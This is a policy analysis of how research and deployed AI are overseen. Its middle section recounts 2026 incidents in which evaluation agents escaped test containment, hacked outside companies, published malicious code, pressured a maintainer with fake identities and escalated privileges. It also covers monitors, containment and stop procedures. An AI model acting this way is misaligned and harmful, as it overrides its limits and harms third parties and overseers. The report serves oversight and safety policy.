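An ethics board weighs the risks to participants against the value of what the researchers might learn, and checks that they choose participants fairly. Consent lets people refuse those risks. US rules allow a board to waive consent when a study involves minimal risk and would be impracticable without the waiver, which is common when researchers only analyse records. Data protection law limits who can see those records and what they can do with them.

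The protocol sets out the study's objective and procedures in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to change the definition of success after they see the results. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart drugs, draws on reporting standards for AI trials to list the extra details that studies of AI need. These include the inputs the model needs, how it fits into clinical work, how people interact with it, what happens when it makes an error and how the researchers will update it.

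The clinician in the loop can reject a bad recommendation for one patient, but can't see that someone has copied the study's records, or that the study includes too few older patients to show whether the model works for them. The board and the researchers are responsible for handling those problems.

Most AI trials seem to carry modest risks. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* (2026) examined 114 trials with available consent documents and rated 62 low risk, 49 medium and 3 high. Trials that share their consent documents may be better run than others, so the sample could understate the risk.

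### Silent deployment

Hospitals can test a model on live patients with almost no effect on their care by using silent deployment, also called shadow mode or a silent trial. The model makes predictions about patients as they arrive, and researchers log the predictions without showing them to clinicians, then later compare them with what happened. In the grid, this is a limiting case of research with a human in the loop, since clinicians make every decision without the model's input.

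A model that predicts how long children will stay in hospital was tested this way at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the model ran on 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024. Clinicians could not see the stored predictions, so the predictions could not influence when a child went home.

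*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one such test, of a model built at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model examined ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Many cases resolve without treatment, while others need surgery to remove an obstruction. The model was meant to tell them apart early and so spare some infants invasive tests.

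The team trained and tested the model on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients. On the scans held back for testing, it had an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients while clinicians treated them as usual. The AUROC fell to 0.50. The model classified all 523 new scans as obstructed, although 387 were not.

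The researchers suspected that the patients had changed, since the new ones were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. They gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney, but the AUROC rose only to 0.51. The main fault was the file format, since the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before passing them to the model, the AUROC rose to about 0.85.

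Kwong and colleagues had used the new scans to find this repair, so they needed other scans to test it independently. They retrained the model on both sets and ran a second silent trial with 711 scans. The AUROC was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on the version, and the model caught at least 97% of obstructed kidneys. It also flagged nearly half of the unobstructed ones. Since only 75 of the 711 scans showed obstructed kidneys, about four in five of the kidneys it flagged would have been unobstructed. The second trial showed that the repair worked, but not that doctors would make better decisions with the model's help.

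*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found no formal guidelines for running silent trials in healthcare. It also found that researchers name and report these trials inconsistently, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a wider review of AI in clinical use. An international project called CANAIRI is preparing guidance, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

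The AI Act's definitions don't mention silent trials either. A silent model runs outside the laboratory on real patients, which fits part of the definition of real-world testing. But it's debatable whether a model meant to advise doctors is being tested "for its intended purpose" when no doctor sees its advice. If Article 60 applies to a high-risk model, every patient must consent. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, which would make the trial a poorer guide to how the model performs on all patients.

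### When staff begin to see the outputs

Once clinicians see the predictions, the model can help or harm patients, and accuracy is no longer the main question. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that the model has become part of an intervention, and that researchers must find out whether the model, staff and response together improve outcomes. A silent trial cannot show this, because a model may predict deterioration perfectly and still be useless if nurses already know which patients are getting worse.

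The researchers therefore need a comparison. Ideally, they randomly assign patients or wards to have alerts or not. If that is impossible, they can introduce the alerts on different wards at different times, or compare patients whose scores are just high enough to trigger an alert with those whose scores are just too low.

Precision can also become a misleading measure once staff act on a model's alerts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients while its alerts are hidden from staff, and 40 of them deteriorate. The hospital then shows the alerts to nurses. Among the next 100 flagged patients, 40 would have deteriorated, but the nurses act quickly and prevent it in 30 of them. The model's measured precision falls from 40% to 10%, even though the alerts worked as the hospital intended. A team that monitored only precision might retrain or abandon a useful model.

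Researchers also have to study the clinicians. If doctors nearly always agree with the model, the model may be good, or the doctors may have stopped checking it. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI that extracted information about quality of care from hospital records. Human error caused nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and human reviewers. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend adjudicating disagreements instead of assuming the human was right. According to the review of AI for heart drugs, early studies with clinicians should also record when they override the model, when the model declines to answer, and whether it disrupts other work.

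Oversight has to change with the evidence. An expedited review granted because the outputs would stay hidden no longer fits the study once they are shown, and a waiver of consent is harder to justify. The protocol must name a person who can switch the alerts off and set the level of harm at which they must do so. If the model is an unapproved medical device, the investigational rules now matter much more, because a wrong output can lead to a wrong treatment. If the hospital shows the alerts without a study, it may have put the model into service.

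### How light should the rules on research be?

The Toronto trial is good evidence for light rules. If doctors had relied on the first version of the model, they would have concluded that every infant's kidney was obstructed. In the silent trial, the same failure only delayed the researchers. Errors found after release do more harm. Kwong and colleagues give the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals adopted widely before an outside evaluation found that it predicted sepsis poorly.

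Regulators also need research to write good rules. The Toronto team first blamed the patients' ages and the side of the kidney, and a rule written at that point might have required more balanced training data without addressing the file format. The AI Act makes some provision for this kind of learning by requiring authorities that run sandboxes to report each year on incidents and lessons, and by allowing them to recommend changes to the Act.

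Heavy rules could also reduce the already short supply of evidence. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for treating sepsis, reports that prospective clinical trials support fewer than 10% of FDA-approved AI medical devices. If a formal study requires months of review and a quality-improvement project requires none, hospitals have a reason to choose the project, even though they would learn less from it.

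The case for light rules on research assumes that a study's effects stay inside it. That assumption fails if patient records leak, if a clinician sees a score that was meant to be hidden, or if a system under test can act on computers outside the laboratory. Errors can then do as much harm as they would in applied use, and they affect people who never agreed to take part. The exemption from stricter rules should therefore cover only contained research, and a developer who wants it should be able to show how the study is contained. In a silent trial, for example, the developer could restrict access to the log of predictions and record who opens it.

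According to the sepsis review, containing a model by running it silently may withhold warnings that doctors could have acted on, which complicates both consent and the claim that nobody yet knows whether the model helps. Patients in a silent trial still receive the usual care, so hiding the warnings is easy to defend early on, when they may be worthless. It becomes harder to defend as evidence grows that the warnings are right. A protocol can set in advance how much evidence would justify moving to a trial in which doctors see them.

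## What oversight do autonomous systems in research need?

An AI agent under test is harder to contain than a model in a silent trial, which only makes predictions that go into a log. The agent runs code and sends requests to other computers, often hundreds of times before anyone reads what it did. In 2026, agents built on several companies' models reached real computers outside the laboratory during tests.

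### The incidents of 2026

The incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations. Testers ask an agent to break into a computer system, usually a simulated one, to learn how much harm the model could do if criminals used it. In a typical exercise, called "capture the flag", the agent must find a piece of information hidden on another machine. The results help developers decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Testers often switch off existing safeguards to learn what the model can do without them.

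The most serious case began with AI agents at OpenAI and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran mainly on a research model that the company did not intend to release. They were not supposed to have internet access, but they left each other messages in a shared internal service, found a way onto the internet, and looked for solutions to their tasks on other companies' computers. In July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

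Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. But in late May, one of OpenAI's teams had already seen forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. When the agents' activity crashed the shared service in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations because the managers handling the outage did not know how significant the messages were.

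The agents gained nothing from the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed in the agents' messages came from those 198. Most agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly concluded that the scoring software would require more, and some continued for days. Other agents refused to take part. One agent paused because the attack seemed unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to, which it treated as authorisation although no person had given any.

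Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that the company carried out after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic found three incidents in six runs, the earliest from April. The prompts given to its model, Claude, described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the environment did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided it.

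In four of the six runs, an older version of Claude attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the company was real but continued. In another run, a newer version published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed anything.

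Google's incidents also involved Irregular, as well as a fictional company with a real company's name and an internet connection left open by mistake. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Irregular had notified the AI companies concerned in late July. Google did not think the incidents required public disclosure and confirmed them only when The Wall Street Journal reported them (The Irish Times, 2026, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*). Google said that the model stopped once it determined that the systems were real, that the companies suffered no damage, and that Google did not regard the behaviour as misalignment (Xinhua, 2026, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*).

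The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models from several developers. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

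| Tester | Internet access during the test | Outside systems or people affected | How the tester found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Hugging Face, and a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal | A security alert, three days after Hugging Face went public |
| Anthropic | Open by mistake | Three organisations | Its own review of old records |
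| Google | Open by mistake | Three companies | Irregular told it about two months later |
| AISI | Open on purpose | An open-source project and users of GitHub, which hosts code | A security alert, about three days after the behaviour began |

These counts do not give a general rate because they come from different kinds of runs. Anthropic found the behaviour in six runs, about one in 23,500, after reviewing every run in which Claude could have reached the internet. AISI found it in ten runs, about one in 12, but counted only runs of a single hard challenge with the internet open. Difficulty may explain part of the gap, since both OpenAI and AISI link the behaviour to tasks that seemed impossible.

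At OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, nobody had to approve the agents' actions, and no evaluation monitoring system tracked them live. In the grid's terms, the human was out of the loop. People could still end the runs, but only after discovering that something was wrong.

### Does the AI Act reach a model in testing?

The AI Act exempts research done before a system's release, except for real-world tests. That exception was written for planned trials, and it is unclear how it applies to a simulation that accidentally reaches real computers.

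Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, explained to Soares the case against applying the Act. Gori called it "product legislation", centred on when a company places something on the market or puts it into service. On a strict reading, a model still in testing is not yet a product, so a provider's duties do not apply to it. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these penalties have little effect on a model that nobody can buy.

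Companies that provide the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. The Commission told Soares that these duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run, the first main stage of training, until the model is retired. On this view, a model is already regulated while it is being tested.

A related argument is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to people interviewed by Bloomberg and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The violation would then be the company's poor risk assessment before the test, and the exemption for the test itself would matter less.

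The Commission's position is stronger for a model that the company later releases than for one that stays in-house, and companies can change their plans. In July, OpenAI called the stronger of the two models in the Hugging Face incident a pre-release model, as Axios reported, but its August account describes an internal model not intended for release. The EU's incident-reporting rules may not cover that model, although it did most of the work in the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The people at Hugging Face faced the same intrusion whatever OpenAI planned to do with the model, so a company's release plans are a poor basis for deciding whether it must report an intrusion.

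Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, identifies at least four readings of the Act that could support this. Under one reading, a developer may put a system built on an unreleased model into service by letting its staff in the EU use it, because "putting into service" includes a developer's own use.

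The law firm Weil reads the Act more narrowly. According to its *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a general-purpose model that a company uses only internally is generally out of scope if it isn't essential to a product or service and doesn't affect individuals' rights. Even under this reading, the Act could arguably cover a model that enters other organisations' systems and takes private data.

According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines. Its first requests for information asked providers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring. In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the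 incidents. Citing that report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies, according to Stanciuc. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. Soares writes that in an earlier incident, in May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. The Commission has also acknowledged, according to Soares, that OpenAI failed to submit the report that the Act required about this incident. The Commission therefore seems to believe that at least some reporting duties apply to incidents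 in testing, but no formal decision has yet confirmed or rejected that view.

Even with clearer jurisdiction, regulators would still have to decide which measures to order. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can answer a market restriction by saying it has shut down one model and moved to another. Pandit suggested that regulators specify the measures they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

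### A company's own use of its models

Unlike a test, which ends, a company's internal use of an unreleased model can continue for months. Suppose engineers at an AI company let such a model write and run the code that trains its successor. The work's purpose is research, and the model is unreleased, although it might count as in service under the "own use" reading of the AI Act. But the company relies on the model's outputs as it would on any other tool's, so under the exposure test this looks more like applied use.

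Autonomous systems in research are the hardest case for the grid because people outside the company may not notice an effect until much later. A flaw in the training code could carry over into the next model and reach the public when the company releases it. An agent that does this research may also need access to valuable systems inside the company, such as the clusters that run experiments. Regulators cannot easily discover any of this unless the company tells them. Andrš considers the question especially important because AI companies already say AI is heavily involved in their own research, and systems that autonomously created their successors might do so entirely in-house.

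The Act's exclusion for internal models might not apply here. Under Weil's first condition, a model that writes much of the code behind a commercial product could be essential to providing that product. That would depend on whether "essential" includes tools for building a product or only components the product needs to run.

California's SB 53 is more explicit and mentions internal deployment directly, as Apollo Research notes. Large developers must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. But the definition of a critical incident mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, along with models that deceive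 their developer to defeat its controls. An intrusion like Gemini's, which hurt nobody, would probably not qualify.

New York modelled its RAISE Act largely on California's law, so its requirement that developers publish a safety framework probably also covers internal use. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and gives them 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

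The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Soares reports that they have committed to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents, and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. If regulators accept the Commission's view that duties start with pre-training, these commitments apply to models used internally before release. They are harder to enforce for models that a company never intends to release.

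OpenAI's experience suggests that companies can monitor internal use. Before the Hugging Face incident, its monitors covered a significant majority of the work that coding agents did for its own staff. But the company did not run them on the cybersecurity evaluations, which were more dangerous because agents with reduced safeguards were trying to break into computers.

### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

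In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out and instruments measure the result. The software then uses the measurement to choose the next experiment. A chemist looking for a better battery material might set the goal and the permitted ingredients in the evening and find the results of dozens of experiments in the morning.

An autonomous chemistry lab is a research setting while no customer relies on its results, but it could cause a fire or release toxic gas on its first run, so it needs physical containment. Robots can work inside a ventilated enclosure with small stocks of each chemical, and a cut-off that the software cannot override can stop the heating above a set temperature. A list of permitted ingredients is not enough, because two ingredients that are harmless alone may react dangerously together. A person could approve each new type of procedure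 and let the software vary the quantities within fixed limits.

These barriers work only while the laboratory's effects stay in the room. Software that can order materials or send samples to other laboratories needs a further approval step for those actions. Anthropic has announced a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices, for a first group of research laboratories and manufacturers. Common technical limits would make it easier to inspect different laboratories in the same way, but a preview is not evidence that such limits prevent accidents.

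### Containing, watching and stopping an agent

If a person had to approve every action of an agent under test, most evaluations would take too long to be useful. The Hugging Face intrusion alone left more than 17,000 recorded events. But most of an agent's actions affect only its own test machine. Testers could monitor those actions without approving each one (human on the loop) and require approval (human in the loop) for the first connection to any outside system that is not on an agreed list.

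Testers need to check a boundary before the test starts. Anthropic stated in its prompt that there was no internet access, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular had made sure of it. OpenAI had tested its barrier, but the agents got through by combining previously unknown flaws in a service inside it. OpenAI is now building networks in which compromising one service is not enough to reach the internet. AISI will require testers to justify internet access each time.

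Instructions are a weaker protection. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope. But when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later replayed its own scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Testers should still give clear instructions but expect some agents to ignore them.

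Live monitoring matters because even a good boundary can fail. OpenAI uses software that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works, and alerts staff to suspicious passages. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the company improved its monitors for the investigation using lessons from this incident. Still, a mediocre monitor running during the test would have been more useful than an excellent review weeks later.

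Whoever receives an alert also needs the authority to stop the test. An OpenAI team saw the warning signs in May but did not trigger a response that ended the activity. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases, which makes sense when agents can do a lot of damage in half an hour.

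Stopping the agent may not remove the danger it has created. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test at OpenAI, another internal model used secret key material left behind by earlier agents to give itself administrator access. In AISI's tests, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had created. Before restarting, testers therefore need to find and delete what the stopped agents left behind.

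Incident reports should go first to the organisations whose systems an agent has broken into, because they may not know about the intrusion. Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July, but the earliest intrusion happened in April. Regulators also need reports, even of intrusions that caused no damage. The mistakes at Anthropic and Google were so similar that an early report about one company's mistake could have led the other to check its tests.

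Outside assessors can look for problems that a company has missed or would prefer not to publicise. OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They produced a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excluded the warnings in May and most of the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

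Assessors who work inside a company depend less on being invited in after something goes wrong. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These arrangements are voluntary, and a company can still exclude the most awkward questions when it agrees to the scope. A law could instead guarantee assessors access to records of internal tests, without letting the company choose the dates.

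### The developers' case against heavier rules

Developers have a good argument against requiring every test to use a finished product's safeguards, because tests without them show what a model might do if someone removed them. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A test under those conditions would have been safer, but it could have hidden the behaviour that testers most needed to see.

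Developers also dispute how alarming the incidents were. Anthropic describes its own as closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the model's aims, and Google took a similar view of Gemini. If that is right, better test environments may solve much of the problem, and the two companies' testing partner has already made changes. The distinction matters less to the organisations whose systems the agents entered. The operational explanation is also incomplete, because one of Anthropic's models continued its attack after recognising that the company was real.

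Heavy penalties could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs without waiting for a regulator to ask, and it published embarrassing results. If regulators fine companies for incidents found in such searches, companies may search less thoroughly. Regulators could reduce this risk by reserving the largest fines for companies that conceal incidents or ignore warnings.

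Another objection is cost. OpenAI paused some training after the incident and has kept its largest planned run on hold while it tests its safeguards, which has been expensive and caused significant delay. A company can do this without a legal order, but its competitors do not have to wait for it. Gori told Soares that competition pressures companies to move quickly. A common rule would impose some of the same costs on all of them, so a cautious company would be at less of a disadvantage.

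These objections are much stronger against rules on how testers configure the model than against rules on containment. Anthropic itself says that testing without the usual safeguards is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. The law could therefore let testers switch off a model's safeguards, provided they have checked its containment and someone is ready to stop the test.

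## What do rules demand when a person must approve the output?

When an organisation adopts an AI system for ordinary use, it no longer has the protections of a study, such as ethics review and a protocol with an end date. Lawmakers then rely more on the people who work with the system. Some rules require an organisation that uses the system to put someone in a position to oversee it, but others apply only to automated decisions, so an organisation can avoid them by having a person take part.

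A reviewer who signs everything without reading it breaches a duty to review. But where human review exempts an organisation from a rule, the same reviewer may save the organisation money, unless the law defines what a reviewer has to do.

### The duty in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes its oversight duty on high-risk systems. These include systems for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in some regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires providers (the companies that develop the systems) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people who do this must be able to:

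- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have overruled it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

A provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

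Nothing on the list requires a person to approve each output. A school could let a system publish exam marks while a teacher monitors them and corrects mistakes, which puts the teacher on the loop. Article 14 therefore regulates how well people can oversee a system, but mostly leaves open whether they are in the loop or on it.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If a stadium's system identifies a visitor as someone banned from games, one guard's agreement is not enough to turn the visitor away. But the two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of this technology,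 so the exemption could remove much of the protection.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Providers therefore have little official guidance on how easy an override must be to use.

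### A reviewer does not change the risk class

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company can't avoid the high-risk duties by promising that a person will check every output. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and adding a person doesn't change that purpose. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight can't also be the reason a system isn't high-risk.

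The Act does have a narrow exit of its own. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed purpose escapes the high-risk class if it meets one of four conditions:

| Condition | Example from the draft guidelines or the Act's recitals |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for |
| It improves the result of finished human work | Polishing a text that a person has drafted |
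| It detects patterns in past human decisions, and doesn't replace or influence them without proper human review | Spotting anomalies in a teacher's grading |
| It prepares for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim |

Human involvement can help a provider show that a system's task is as limited as these conditions require. But a system that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than prepare for an assessment, even if an official makes the final decision. A provider also cannot meet these conditions by splitting a system into modules that each look harmless, because the European Commission would assess the modules together, including linked AI agents.

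The exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their health, reliability or economic situation. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, but the European Commission's *Article 6* requires them to document their reasoning before release and register the system. The 2026 amendments kept the registration requirement but reduced the information that providers must supply, according to the law firm Steptoe. Regulators can therefore at least find the companies that used the exemption and ask for their reasons.

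### More human involvement as the impact rises

In Canada, too, the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies even if an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive covers systems that make administrative decisions and systems that only help officers make them.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete and publish an assessment of a system's impact before putting the system into production, and to update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. The assessment is a questionnaire that produces a score, which places the project at one of four levels. The score reflects factors such as the effects on people's economic interests, how long those effects last and whether they are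 reversible.

The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. For example, a system might renew a routine permit by itself, while an officer would have to decide whether to end someone's long-term disability benefit. The law firm Osler lists other measures that can depend on the level, including expert peer review, staff training, backup plans and approval by senior officials.

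According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, adopting the required measures does not lower a project's impact level. A department therefore can't argue that having an officer lowers the system's impact enough to remove the need for one.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose a similar match between risk and oversight for organisations in general, with a person in the loop for high- and medium-risk uses and on the loop for low-risk ones. They concede that review causes delay, which can do harm in a medical emergency. Canada's directive avoids much of this problem because it covers administrative decisions, which can usually wait a few days.

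### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The best-known exemption for human involvement is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the GDPR's recitals is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

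An organisation can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if a human genuinely takes part in the decision, although the rest of the GDPR does.

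The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this exemption in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it merely supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

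The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also noted that accepting SCHUFA's argument would leave applicants with no one to ask about their score. The agency would not have to explain it because it had made no decision, and the lender often could not because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

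Under the ruling, the step that settles the result matters more than the last step in the process. Having a lender's employee enter every refusal by hand does not protect the agency if the employee nearly always follows the score. Following the score in "almost all cases" counts as drawing "strongly" on it, but the court set no minimum, so it is unclear whether following it in 70% of cases would count.

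### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy agency finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025. Businesses that already use this technology for significant decisions (those about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare) must comply by 1 January 2027. Businesses must notify people beforehand, explain on request how they used the technology, and let people opt out or, in many cases, appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

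The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

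A business whose reviewers do all three avoids these duties. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for example by supplying a score that was a key factor in it. The agency dropped that wording after businesses objected that it was too broad. The final definition sets strict requirements for reviewers, but the rules do not cover a score that a diligent reviewer finds persuasive, however much it influences the result.

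### Advice that a doctor can check

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must work with medical information, support a professional's recommendations, and not analyse medical images or certain other signals. The clinician must also be able to independently review the basis for the advice, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

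A program could qualify if it recommends a drug and shows the patient's test results, the guideline it applied and the studies behind that guideline. A program that gives only a risk score probably could not. The breast-screening tool described earlier reads images, so it remains a device even if a radiologist signs every report.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which applies this law, has said that advice for time-critical decisions does not qualify, because a clinician in a hurry can't review its basis. The FDA also used to expect exempt software to offer a list of options. It relaxed that guidance in January 2026 and now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

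The FDA's test depends on the software's design and intended use, while California's depends on what the reviewer does. If a hospital gives its doctors one minute per patient, they may stop reading the evidence behind the recommendations, but the software can still keep its FDA exemption. The advantage of the FDA's test is that a manufacturer can establish its product's legal status before selling it, without knowing how every hospital will use it.

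### One loan refusal, two clerks

Suppose someone applies for a bank loan. The bank's software predicts the chance of repayment from income and payment history, and returns a low score. A clerk must confirm the result before the bank sends its refusal. In the grid, this is applied use with a human in the loop.

At one bank, the clerk sees only the score and a button. At another, the clerk reads the whole file, understands what the score measures, can phone the applicant, and can approve the loan without a manager's permission.

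| Regime | Clerk who sees only the score | Clerk who reviews the file |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision | Article 22 probably does not apply |
| California's rules, if they cover the data | Automated decision-making technology | Not covered |

Under the AI Act, neither clerk affects the classification. Scoring people's creditworthiness is a listed purpose, and the Article 6(3) exemption doesn't apply because evaluating an applicant's economic situation is profiling. From December 2027, both banks will need competent people with the power to override the system. The loan's purpose can affect the classification, however. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, software used solely for holiday loans would not be high-risk, because the Commission does not consider such loans essential. Software that assesses only companies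 would also fall outside this category.

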